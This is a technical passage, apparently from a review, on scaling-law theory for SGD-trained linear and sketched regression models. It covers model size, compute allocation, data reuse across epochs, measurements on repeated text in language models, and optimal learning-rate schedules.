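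**The eigenvalues** barely change. If s_i is the i-th column of S, then

SHSᵀ = Σ λ_i s_i s_iᵀ.

Each column s_i has length about 1. The first M/3 columns are close enough to perpendicular that their part of the sum has eigenvalues within a constant factor of λ_1, ..., λ_(M/3). The later columns, which are too numerous to be perpendicular, spread over all M dimensions and add roughly (1/M) Σ_(i>M/3) λ_i to every eigenvalue. For λ_i = i^(−a), this addition is of order M^(−a), the same as λ_M. The j-th eigenvalue of SHSᵀ is therefore of order j^(−a) for every j up to M. Lin and colleagues prove this for all sketches except a fraction that is exponentially small in M.

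The argument depends on the power law. For the more slowly decaying spectrum i^(−1) ln^(−β)(i + 1), the later columns add about ln M times λ_M, which raises the smallest eigenvalues.

### The law

The main theorem of Lin and colleagues covers b = a, and a second theorem covers every b between 1 and a + 1. With σ² = 1 and γ below a constant that depends on a, the error in excess of σ² is, up to constants,

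M^(−(b−1)) + (N_eff γ)^(−(b−1)/a) + min(M, (N_eff γ)^(1/a))/N_eff.

The terms are the approximation, bias and variance errors. The upper and lower bounds match for all finite M and N, up to factors that depend only on a and b. Earlier bounds for random-feature models also did not grow with M, but they required M to be large enough to make the approximation error negligible. For averaged SGD with a constant stepsize, the law is the same with N in place of N_eff.

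The approximation error has this form because M numbers can capture at most M directions. For b = a, the best choice is to keep the first M eigenvectors, which leaves an error of Σ_(i>M) i^(−a), or about M^(−(a−1))/(a − 1). A random sketch does worse only by a constant factor. We can estimate this factor with the approximate formula used earlier for interpolation. If κ makes the learnabilities L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) sum to M instead of N, the approximation error is about

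Σ (1 − L_i) λ_i⟨v_i, w*⟩².

For a = b = 2 this is about 2.5/M, compared with 1/M for the best M directions.

The bias error is the same as for a model of unlimited size, because the sketch preserves the eigenvalues that determine it. The number of directions that contribute to the variance error is at most M, and at most the number SGD has time to learn. Once M exceeds (N_eff γ)^(1/a), additional weights add almost no noise, so the variance error stops growing with M.

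The table shows the effect for a = 1.5, b = 2, σ² = 1 and N_eff = 1,000,000 (about 25 million samples), ignoring constants.

| Model size M | Approximation error | Variance error, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0021 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0020 |

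With the large stepsize, the error at first follows the textbook pattern: it is lowest near M = 1,000 and about five times higher at M = 10,000. It then levels off. With the smaller stepsize, which is best for large models at this sample size, the error keeps falling as M grows. So for easy targets (b > a), a bigger model is always at least as good only if one tunes the stepsize to the amount of data.

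The stepsize matters much less for small models. When M is below about N_eff^(1/b), any stepsize between M^a/N_eff and 1 gives an error of the same order. At M = 100, this range is 0.001 to 1.

### Does the variance error really disappear?

Lin and colleagues say that the variance error disappears from their scaling law, but as explained earlier, in a model of unlimited size with b = a and a constant initial stepsize, it falls no faster than the bias error. To see what a limited model size changes, let k = min(M, (N_eff γ)^(1/a)), the number of directions that the model can represent and SGD has time to learn. Up to constants, the approximation and bias errors add up to k^(−(b−1)), and the variance error is σ²k/N_eff. Their ratio is

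variance / (approximation + bias) ≈ σ²k^b/N_eff.

For b = a, this ratio grows with M until M reaches about (N_eff γ)^(1/a), and then stays near γσ². In larger models the variance error goes unnoticed because it never dominates, and because it falls with the same exponent as the bias:

bias + variance ≈ (γ^(−(a−1)/a) + σ²γ^(1/a)) N_eff^(−(a−1)/a).

Anyone who fits a two-term law to such data includes the variance in the coefficient of the data term.

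If M stays fixed while N grows, the ratio tends to zero like σ²M^a/N_eff. For hard targets with b < a, the ratio tends to zero at any model size, at least as fast as N_eff^(−(1−b/a)).

### Dividing a compute budget

Each step of SGD updates M weights, so Lin and colleagues measure the cost of training by C = MN. Suppose that b ≤ a and the stepsize is constant. At a fixed cost, a larger model has a smaller approximation error but sees fewer samples, and the best compromise makes the two errors equal in order. Ignoring logarithms, this requires M^(−(b−1)) ≈ N^(−(b−1)/a), so N ≈ M^a and

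M ≈ C^(1/(a+1)), N ≈ C^(a/(a+1)), error ≈ C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)).

The exponent b drops out of the split because making the target harder slows both errors in the same proportion.

For a = b = 2 and C = 10^12, the best model has 10,000 weights and trains on 100 million samples, with approximation and bias errors of about 0.0001 each. At the same C, a model ten times smaller trains on a billion samples and has about five times the error, while a model ten times larger trains on 10 million samples and has only about 1.6 times the error. When the best size is uncertain, it is therefore safer here to make the model too large than too small.

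The logarithm in N_eff changes these numbers noticeably. If we require N_eff ≈ M² instead of N ≈ M², the best model has about 3,300 weights and is trained on about 300 million samples.

Lin and colleagues summarise their rule as a data size slightly larger than the model size, but this is accurate only when the spectral exponent a is close to 1. The example uses 10,000 samples per weight, and the ratio grows with the budget. The variance error is also largest relative to the other errors at the best split, where N ≈ M^a makes the ratio σ²M^a/N about σ². Label noise therefore contributes a fixed share of the error even at the optimal split.

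Easy targets need a smaller stepsize and a different split of compute between weights and samples. For a < b < a + 1, the best choice is M ≈ C^(1/(b+1)) and N ≈ C^(b/(b+1)), with γ ≈ C^(−(b−a)/(b+1)). For a = 2, b = 2.5 and the same budget, this gives about 2,700 weights, 370 million samples and a stepsize of about 0.02.

### The simulations

In the simulations described earlier, Lin and colleagues also varied the model size. They fitted

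σ² + c₁/M^a₁ + c₂/N_eff^a₂

to the measured errors, and the model exponents, like the data exponents, came out close to the predictions. Inputs with 20,000 dimensions (for a = 1.5) or 2,000 dimensions (for a = 2) stood in for infinitely many.

| Spectral exponent a | Model exponent a₁, fitted | Predicted, a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.0 |

Both model exponents come out slightly too high, probably in part because the input dimension is finite. The approximation error must reach zero when M reaches the input dimension, so it falls faster than the infinite-dimensional formula predicts. The approximate formula with the learnabilities gives exponents of about 0.53 and 1.04 at M = 100, and higher values as M grows.

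The measured errors in these simulations follow the power law closely, while the theorem guarantees only that the error stays within a constant factor of it. But the fit has no separate variance term, so a good fit does not show that the variance is negligible. With b = a, a variance error that is a fixed fraction of the bias would fit just as well.

### Training to convergence

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, had already derived power laws from a similar linear model, which uses M combinations of a larger pool of features. Their labels have no noise, b equals a, and training continues until the training error reaches its minimum. They found that the error falls like M^(−(a−1)) in the model size when N goes to infinity, and like N^(−(a−1)) in the number of samples when M goes to infinity. They derived these exponents with the replica method from statistical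 physics, which does not give a rigorous proof.

The two exponents are equal because features and samples play interchangeable roles in this problem. M random features restrict the fit to a random M-dimensional subspace, and N random samples restrict it to an N-dimensional one. One-pass SGD breaks this symmetry because it learns only about N^(1/a) directions from N clean samples, while full training can learn roughly N. For a = 2 and a million samples, ignoring constants, the error is 0.001 after one pass and 0.000001 after full training. With noisy labels, one pass has the lower error, because a model of unlimited size that fits the labels exactly keeps an excess risk of about (a − 1)σ².

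Bahri and colleagues also studied how more data reduces the error when model size is the limit. The error then approaches its limiting value like 1/N, whatever the spectrum. The law of Lin and colleagues also gives this 1/N behaviour, since its variance error at fixed M is σ²M/N_eff. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) stress that the 1/N law does not belong to a separate regime, because one resource is always the bottleneck, with an exponent that depends on the data and the task, and the others add corrections with exponent 1.

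### Adding training time

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, treat training time as a third resource, alongside model size and dataset size. They study gradient descent with very small steps on a fixed training set, and extend the analysis to one-pass SGD. They use dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the random data and random sketch with their typical effect on each direction. This approximation becomes accurate for large systems.

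The exponents arise because each resource limits learning to roughly the first k directions, where k is about M for the model, N for the data and t^(1/a) for training time t. The unlearned signal is then k^(−(b−1)). (Bordelon and colleagues use a for the source exponent and b for the spectral exponent.) To allocate compute, Bordelon and colleagues add the separate power laws and minimise the sum, which gives M ≈ C^(1/(a+1)), as in the one-pass theory for b ≤ a. They assume that the errors add, and Lin and colleagues prove it for one-pass SGD. One-pass SGD also needs much less compute, because a step of gradient descent on the full training set takes N times as much.

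The mean-field equations also show why several small models cannot replace a large one. Averaging the predictions of models with different random sketches removes the error that varies between sketches, but every model still misses most of the directions beyond the M-th. For b = a, the approximate formula implies that averaging infinitely many such models divides the approximation error by only a. When a = 2, averaging therefore halves the error, while using a single model ten times larger divides it by ten.

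### Targets that depend on few directions

These theories agree on how the error depends on model size when b < a + 1, but disagree for easier targets. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the easier targets. It studies the same kind of sketched model, trained by one-pass SGD with Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a constant stepsize.

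They start from an equation in which the expected error after t steps equals the error that gradient descent would have plus a weighted sum of SGD's errors at earlier steps. The sum appears because each earlier error scatters into other directions. Wu and colleagues' proof for the last iterate uses an inequality of the same form. For Gaussian inputs, the inequality becomes an equation from which one can compute the whole training curve.

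For a > 1, the solution is of the order of a sum of four terms. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of signSGD in Linear Regression*, write it with the stepsize included, which in terms of a and b gives:

| Source of error | Size, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Approximation | M^(−min(b−1, a)) |
| Signal not yet learned | (γN)^(−(b−1)/a) |
| Distortion by the sketch, for b > a + 1 | M^(−1)(γN)^(−(a−1)/a) |
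| Scattering by random inputs | γ(γN)^(−(2−1/a)) |

A target that depends only on the first input coordinate, x₁, shows why the approximation error stops improving at M^(−a). The sketch mixes x₁ with all the other coordinates. A linear model can separate x₁ from the other leading coordinates, but not from the infinitely many small ones. These small coordinates act like noise of variance about M^(−a) in each coordinate of z, so the model cannot recover x₁ with an error below about M^(−a).

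Bordelon and colleagues instead give the mean-field exponent min(b − 1, 2a). For a = 2, b = 4 and M = 1,000, their formula gives about 10^(−9), while the formula from Paquette and colleagues, with exponent min(b − 1, a), gives about 10^(−6). The smaller value comes from a sum with (1 − L_i)² in place of 1 − L_i. That sum is the error of the average prediction over infinitely many sketches, so it leaves out how much a single sketch deviates from the average. The exponent min(b − 1, a) is correct for an individual model.

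The distortion term has the same origin. The sketch moves a small part of the leading signal, about λ_j/M for the j-th direction, into directions that SGD learns slowly. This happens only at finite M, which also explains why b = a + 1 is a boundary for finite models, whereas for unlimited ones the last iterate keeps improving.

The best way to spend a compute budget changes accordingly:

| Target | Errors that balance | Best M | Error at the best M |
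|---|---|---|---|
| b < a + 1 | approximation and unlearned signal | C^(1/(a+1)) | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) |
| a + 1 < b < 2a | distortion and unlearned signal | C^(1−a/b) | C^(−(1−1/b)) |
| b > 2a | distortion and scattering | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2a))) |

The other four of the seven cases in the title have a < 1, where the total variance of the inputs grows with their dimension. In the last two rows of the table, it is always better to stop training before the model reaches its approximation error and use the compute for a larger model.

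Paquette and colleagues note that laws with only two terms, including the one by Lin and colleagues, give the right compute split only in the first row. This is not much of an objection to the theorem, which assumes b < a + 1. The label noise is a larger difference. For a = 2, b = 2.5 and C = 10^12, the best model has 10,000 weights when the labels are noiseless, but about 2,700 when the noise has variance 1. With noisy labels, a constant stepsize also leaves the noise floor described earlier, which the halving schedule removes.

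### What each derivation establishes

| Paper | Labels | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahri and colleagues | noiseless | to the minimum of the training error | exponents for M or N when the other is infinite, by a heuristic method |
| Bordelon and colleagues | noise allowed | gradient descent, or one-pass SGD | mean-field equations for large systems, with heuristic exponents for each bottleneck |
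| Paquette and colleagues | noiseless | one-pass SGD, constant stepsize | a numerically accurate training curve for large M, and a power law up to constants |
| Lin and colleagues | noise variance of order 1 | one-pass SGD, halving stepsize | proved bounds for all finite M and N, up to constants |

Only Lin and colleagues prove every step, but their constants are unknown, so their theorem cannot be used to predict an actual error. Paquette and colleagues come closer to exact asymptotics by giving the leading constant for several of the separate terms. The constant for the unlearned signal, for example, agrees with the gamma-function formula for gradient descent. Their total is still exact only up to a constant factor, and they leave one step unproved, in which they replace a random matrix with a deterministic approximation.

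The numerical evidence for that step is good. In a test with a = 1.4, b = 2.8 and models of 200 to 12,800 weights, the error at the best model size fell with a fitted exponent of 0.648 in compute, compared with a predicted 0.643. Two estimates of the exponent for the best model size were 0.508 and 0.525, compared with a predicted 0.5.

Elsewhere the measured exponents converged much more slowly. They were still changing at model sizes that take a full day on an A100 GPU, and near some of the boundaries between cases they settled only at extremely large scales. An experiment can therefore show a clean power law whose exponent differs from the one at larger scales, even in a linear model whose true exponents are known.

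## What changes when the same data are used more than once?

The proofs for one-pass SGD rely on every sample being new. When SGD draws a new sample, the current weights do not depend on that input or on the noise in its label, so one can average over the sample while holding the error in the weights fixed. Every recursion for the squared errors uses this step. The step fails on a second pass because the first-pass updates have made the weights depend on each sample and the noise in its label.

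Noise also builds up faster over K passes through N samples than over one pass through KN fresh samples. In a direction that SGD has barely begun to learn, KN fresh samples add KN independent noise terms to the weights, so the squared error is proportional to KN. With reuse, SGD adds each of N noise terms K times, so the squared error is proportional to K²N, which is K times as large. Reuse gives SGD more time to learn, but it does not average out more noise. In the directions that SGD has learned, the weights settle near the best fit to the training labels, and each direction adds about σ²/N to the error however often SGD revisits the data. Fresh samples would reduce that to σ²/(KN).

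### Gradient descent as the reference

The remedy is to hold the training set fixed and treat it as the population. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, study SGD that picks one of the N training samples at random at every step. Given the training set, each pick is independent of the current weights. Because the update is linear in the weights, their average over all possible picks is exactly what gradient descent on the training error would produce with the same stepsizes. Hence

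expected excess risk of SGD = excess risk of gradient descent + fluctuation error.

The fluctuation error measures how far SGD deviates from gradient descent, and it is never negative. Gradient descent is therefore always at least as accurate as SGD with the same stepsize and number of steps.

For the first part, Zou and colleagues use the similarity between gradient descent and ridge regression. For the second, they assume more weights than samples, so that the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ fits every training label. Each step then gives

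w_t − ŵ = (I − γxxᵀ)(w_(t−1) − ŵ).

This is the noiseless case of the one-pass theory, with ŵ replacing w* and the covariance of the training inputs replacing H. The training covariance and H have different eigenvectors, as in the comparison with ridge regression. Zou and colleagues split H into the training covariance and a remainder, which they bound separately. For a fixed spectrum, the remainder shrinks like 1/√N.

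Gradient descent is more accurate per step but uses all N samples each time. Suppose λ_i = i^(−2), N = 10,000, the noise has variance 1, and the coordinates of w* are equally large on average. Ignoring logarithms, gradient descent needs about N² = 100 million single-sample gradients to reach its best rate, N^(−1/2). SGD with a constant stepsize needs about N^1.5, or one million, because only small steps keep the fluctuation error of its last iterate low. One pass with a decaying stepsize reaches the same rate with 10,000 gradients, so this comparison is not an argument for reusing data. Extra passes improve the rate only when b is smaller than a, and here b = a.

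### Which targets benefit from more passes?

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues had shown in 2018 that the best number of passes on hard targets grows with the sample size. Lin, Wu and Bartlett added model size in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*. They train the same sketched model as in the one-pass law, but take L steps on N Gaussian samples and halve the stepsize every L/log L steps. With L_eff = L/log L, σ² = 1 and b < a + 1, the error in excess of σ² is, up to constants,

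M^(−(b−1)) + (L_eff γ)^(−(b−1)/a) + min(M, (L_eff γ)^(1/a))/N + fluctuation error,

where the fluctuation error is at most of order

γ log N × [(L_eff γ)^(−(a−1)/a) + (L_eff γ)^(1/a)/N].

The theorem requires the stepsize γ to be at most of order 1/log N and the product L_eff γ to be somewhat below N^a. When data are reused, the number of steps determines how many directions SGD learns, while the error from noise is still divided by the number of distinct samples, as in the one-pass law.

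For hard targets (b < a), the fluctuation error never dominates. The error from unlearned signal keeps falling until L_eff γ reaches about N^(a/b), where it roughly equals the error from noise. Reaching that point takes about N^(a/b − 1) passes and raises the data exponent from (b − 1)/a to (b − 1)/b, provided that M is at least about N^(1/b). In the earlier example with a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 16 times. For a < b < a + 1, one tuned pass already achieves the exponent (b − 1)/b, and these bounds don't determine whether more passes would lower the constant.

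The table continues this example with N = 1,000,000 and a model of unlimited size. It omits constants, logarithms and the fluctuation error. The last column gives the number of fresh samples a single pass would need to reach the same total.

| Passes | Directions learned | Unlearned signal | Noise | Total | Equivalent fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 1 million |
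| 4 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 3.1 million |
| 10 | 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 5.6 million |
| 40 | 6,300 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 8.4 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 6.8 million |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 13,000 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten passes, and the total is lowest at about 40.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett ran simulations with the same a and b, using 1,000 weights and 10,000 input dimensions, and fitted exponents close to the predicted 0.25 and 0.33. They went through the samples in order on each pass, as practitioners usually do, although the theorem assumes that SGD picks samples at random.

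Reusing data can also reduce the number of samples, N, needed for a given compute budget. With a cost of C = LM, the best model size and the error rate for hard targets stay the same as in one pass, but N can fall from C^(a/(a+1)) to C^(b/(a+1)). For C = 10^12 in this example, that is a drop from 100 million samples to 1 million.

### How much fresh data is a repeated dataset worth?

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective reuse rate E(K, N) as the factor by which a dataset of N samples would have to grow for one pass to match K passes, with the best constant stepsize in each case. This is the last column of the table divided by N. The theorem of Lin, Wu and Bartlett gives the rate only up to a constant factor, so it cannot determine whether a repeated sample is worth as much as a fresh one or only half as much. Yan and colleagues prove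 that E(K, N)/K tends to 1 as N grows, as long as K stays well below a limit that depends on the problem.

In their first case, the dimension d is fixed and the smallest eigenvalue λ_d is positive. To remove the starting error in one pass, SGD needs a stepsize of about log N/(2λ_d N). This leaves the last iterate with a noise floor of σ² tr(H) log N/(4λ_d N). K passes allow a stepsize about K times smaller and so lower this floor K-fold, but fitting the same labels repeatedly adds an error of σ²d/N that no number of passes removes. The reuse rate therefore levels off at about

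tr(H) log N/(4λ_d d).

If all eigenvalues are equal, this is a quarter of ln N, or 2.3 for N = 10,000 and 3.5 for a million.

That ceiling grows with N only because the comparison uses a constant stepsize. Yan and colleagues point out that if the stepsize decays like 1/t, one pass already comes within a constant factor of σ²d/N, where the constant depends on λ_1/λ_d. The ceiling on the reuse rate then does not grow with N.

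The second case gives a stronger reason why larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times. Each input contains a single feature, as if every sample were one word. Feature i appears with probability proportional to i^(−p) and is scaled so that its covariance eigenvalue is i^(−a), with a > p > 1. The labels have no noise, and the coordinates of w* are equally large on average. A dataset of N samples contains roughly the N^(1/p) most common features, but one pass learns only about N^(1/a) of them. Further passes are as good as fresh data until SGD has learned every feature in the dataset, which takes about N^(a/p − 1) passes. More passes then add nothing, because the remaining error comes from features that never appeared.

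With a = 4.5 and p = 3.5, the predicted exponent for the number of useful passes is 2/7 (0.286), and Yan and colleagues measured 0.279 in a simulation. Ignoring constants, the predicted exponent gives about 14 useful passes at N = 10,000 and about 52 at N = 1,000,000. Here b = a, and in that case the theorem for noisy labels gives multiple passes no better rate than one pass. Repetition helps more with clean labels because there is no noise to fit.

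### Measurements on repeated text

The standard reference on repetition in language models was for some years Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that up to four epochs (passes) were nearly as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than after one epoch on 178 billion. They fitted the equivalent amount of fresh data, as a multiple of the dataset, by

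1 + R*(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R*)), with R* ≈ 15.

This gives 3.7 for four epochs and never exceeds 16.

In linear theory too, a few epochs are nearly as good as new data, but R* varies with the dataset. Yan and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on each of five datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They compared these runs with one on 200 billion fresh tokens. The reuse rate stayed close to K up to about five epochs. It fell below 0.75K at about 5.21 + 0.80 log N epochs, where N is the dataset size in billions of tokens. With natural logarithms, this gives 3.9 epochs for the smallest dataset and 5.8 for the largest. With a decaying stepsize, the coefficient of log N rose to 2.35. The datasets span only a factor of ten in size, too little to tell a logarithm from a small power of N.

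All five runs used the same model, so a larger dataset also meant more data per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, separated the two effects and found that data per parameter mattered more:

- With one billion unique tokens for every model, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for 127 million parameters, but after fewer than 4 for 2 billion.
- With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

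The second result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the linear theory, in which the best number of passes on a hard target grows like N^(a/b − 1) even if the model grows with the data. A constant best number would fit that formula only if b were close to a.

Chai and Xiong estimated the value of repeated tokens by comparing each run on repeated data with measured one-epoch runs of the same model, rather than with a fitted formula. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after about 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 epochs, where the training tokens include repeats. That was four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

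They also measured how much worse repeated data are than the same number of fresh tokens. This cost was nearly proportional to

(K − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

In the linear theory, the corresponding added loss for a model with few weights is about σ²(M/N)(1 − 1/K). It depends on weights per sample in the same way but levels off as K grows, while the added loss in language models was still rising at 16 epochs, the most tested in these runs. The order of the data also matters, and the linear theorems do not cover it. Replaying each part of the dataset several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

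Another problem with Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is that it never predicts that repetition will make a model worse. They had seen the loss rise in some long runs, but expected suitable regularization to prevent it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds an overfitting penalty to the usual scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the same product that Chai and Xiong measured.

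They then trained the models that each formula predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, the 2023 formula's predicted optimum was 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3 (lower is better). The predicted optimum from the version of their law with four fitted penalty constants was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model reached 17.7.

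Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found that laws with separate terms for model size and data are a poor fit for repeated data. The linear theorem combines model size and data in its noise term, min(M, (L_eff γ)^(1/a))/N.

### Where overfitting returns

In the linear theory with noisy labels, overfitting returns once L_eff γ is well above N^(a/b). If the model is large, the noise term dominates and grows like L^(1/a)/N, as in the last row of the table. After about N^(a−1) passes, SGD has learned as many directions as there are samples, and the error is of order σ², as it is for exact interpolation with a power-law spectrum. If the model has fewer weights than samples, the noise term stops growing at about σ²M/N. On the benign spectra, overfitting is harmless in the limit of infinitely many passes, because SGD converges to the minimum-norm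 interpolator and, as Zou and colleagues show, the fluctuation error vanishes.

Clean labels do not always prevent overfitting. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, use mean-field equations to study sketched models with exactly as many weights as samples, so that the model is only just able to fit the data. Let τ be the stepsize times the number of steps. Once τ exceeds about N^a, the test error of gradient descent with very small steps contains a part that grows like

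N^(−(b − 1 + a/2)) τ^(1/2).

This part starts at about N^(−(b−1)), the size of the error that remains at that point, and doubles whenever the training time quadruples. It comes from differences between random sketches, so averaging k models divides it by k and makes the best stopping time later.

Yang and colleagues observed the same benefit in language models. With 10 to 100 million unique tokens, the validation loss of a single model was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Averaging the outputs of several models reduced the rise. With the same training compute, four models together reached a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width. Stronger regularization also helps. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, and Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times its usual value cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

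## What do the results say about schedules, batch size and other optimisers?

The last-iterate bounds so far each cover one stepsize schedule and give only the final error. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives one formula for the whole loss curve of one-pass SGD under any schedule. One can also use this formula to search for the best schedule.

### One formula for every schedule

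Let u_t be the sum of the stepsizes up to step t, u the sum over the whole run, and B the batch size, which is the number of fresh samples whose gradients SGD averages at each step. For power-law spectra and targets, the error in excess of σ² is, up to constants,

M^(−(b−1)) + e(u) + Σ_t (γ_t²/B) K(u − u_t) [σ² + e(u_t)], where

e(v) = (1 + v)^(−(b−1)/a)

K(v) = (1 + v)^(−(2−1/a)).

The first term is the approximation error. The second is the signal that SGD has not yet learned, and the schedule affects it only through the summed stepsizes, which Li and colleagues call intrinsic time. In the last term, step t adds noise in proportion to γ_t²/B, and the forgetting kernel K gives the share of that noise remaining after the later steps. Stopping the sums partway through a run gives the error at that point.

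These are the bias and variance errors of the last-iterate analysis in continuous time. In that analysis, the label noise of step t adds σ²λ_i²γ_t² Π_(j>t) (1 − γ_jλ_i)² to the error along v_i. For small stepsizes the product is about exp(−2λ_i(u − u_t)), and summing over the directions gives

K(v) = Σ λ_i² exp(−2λ_i v).

The noise has decayed in directions with eigenvalues well above 1/v. The remaining directions, from about i = v^(1/a) onwards, contribute a total of order v^(−(2−1/a)). The same replacement turns the bias of gradient descent into e(u). With a constant stepsize and B = 1, summing the kernel recovers the noise floor γσ² tr(H)/2.

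Because the inputs are random, the current excess risk also adds noise to later steps, as in Paquette and colleagues' equation. Li and colleagues show that for small stepsizes it is enough to count one round of this feedback. Doubling the lag v reduces K(v) by only a constant factor, so the noise left after two rounds is at most a constant times the noise left after one. Zhao and colleagues' condition for tail averages relies on the same property.

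The theorem describes a stochastic differential equation that approximates SGD, and for random sketches it requires b ≤ a + 1.

### Three schedules compared

Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) briefly increases the stepsize at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. The developers of the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used it. Li and colleagues compared it with a constant stepsize and with exponential decay, a smooth version of the geometric schedule. The table gives the rates for a model of unlimited size with the best peak stepsize. The numerical errors are for a = 2 and a million samples, ignoring constants. The last row is for the optimal schedules derived below.

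| Schedule | Hard targets, b < a | Error, b = 1.5 | Easy targets, b > a | Error, b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | N^(−(b−1)/(a+b−1)) | 0.063 | same formula | 0.0027 |
| Exponential decay | (N/log N)^(−(b−1)/a) | 0.061 | (N/log N)^(−(b−1)/b) | 0.0012 |
| WSD | N^(−(b−1)/a) | 0.032 | N^(−(b−1)/b) (log N)^((1−1/a)(b−1)/b) | 0.0006 |
| Optimal | N^(−(b−1)/a) | 0.032 | N^(−(b−1)/b) | 0.00025 |

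Exponential decay from γ to γ/N reduces the sum of the stepsizes to about γN/log N. On the hard target, this smaller sum cancels nearly all of the schedule's advantage over a constant stepsize, even at a million samples. WSD keeps the sum at order γN and still removes most of the noise at the end.

In simulations with a = 4 and b = 3, the formula closely followed the average of 1,000 SGD runs under cosine, WSD-like and cyclic schedules. Li and colleagues then tested it on language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. They fitted it to the loss curve from a schedule that cuts the stepsize at 80% and 90% of the run, and it accurately predicted the curves for cosine and WSD. They also computed the schedule that minimised the final loss predicted by the fitted formula for another model with 1 billion parameters. This schedule resembled WSD, but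 its stepsize ended far below the customary tenth of the peak, and training with it gave a lower loss than all three standard schedules.

The constants came from the loss curves, so these tests support the form of the law but do not show that a language model has the spectrum and target of a linear problem.

### The best schedule for the last iterate

Two papers solved for the optimal schedule in February 2026: Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, and *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*. The shape follows from a change of variable. Let χ be the sum of the stepsizes still to come at time t, so that γ_t = −χ′. While χ is large, the noise term is about

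σ² ∫ χ′² χ^(−(2−1/a)) dt.

In terms of q = χ^(1/(2a)), this equals 4a²σ² ∫ q′² dt. For a fixed starting value and a final value of zero, the integral is smallest when q falls at a constant speed. Hence χ = u(1 − t/N)^(2a), and

γ_t = (2au/N)(1 − t/N)^(2a−1).

For a = 2 this is a cubic decay, so the stepsize at the halfway point is an eighth of its peak. The noise term is of order σ²u^(1/a)/N. Since u^(1/a) is the number of head directions k*, the noise term is of order σ²k*/N, without the logarithmic factor that appears under the geometric schedule.

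The logarithm disappears because power decay spreads the steps differently over the directions. A geometric schedule gives every head direction about N/log N steps at a suitable stepsize, while power decay gives direction i about N√(i/k*). The few leading directions get fewer such steps than under the geometric schedule, but most head directions get nearly N, and the total noise from the head directions is of order σ²k*/N.

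For easy targets, the best u is of order N^(a/b), so the peak stepsize shrinks like N^(a/b − 1), as in the earlier power-law analysis. For hard targets, the best u would require stepsizes above the stability limit. SGD should then stay at the limit and decay only over the last n steps. A longer decay reduces the noise, which is of order n^(−(1−1/a)), but gives up summed stepsizes of order n, which adds about n × N^(−1−(b−1)/a) of unlearned signal. Balancing the two gives

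n/N ≈ N^(−(a−b)/(2a−1)).

For a = 2 and b = 1.5, ignoring constants, the decay phase takes up 10% of a run with a million samples and 3% of one with a billion. So WSD, apart from its warmup, is close to optimal for hard targets, but for easy targets it is better to decay the learning rate from the start.

Bordelon and Mori also optimised the exact recursion for the squared errors numerically, in a model with 500 weights, and the fitted exponents agreed with the theory. For b = 3.5 and a = 5, the optimal schedule has exponent 0.5 and the best constant stepsize has exponent 0.33. When a = 2, these exponents are 0.71 and 0.56. Stepsizes that fall as a power of the time since the start had no better exponent than constant ones, even when tuned to the length of the run.

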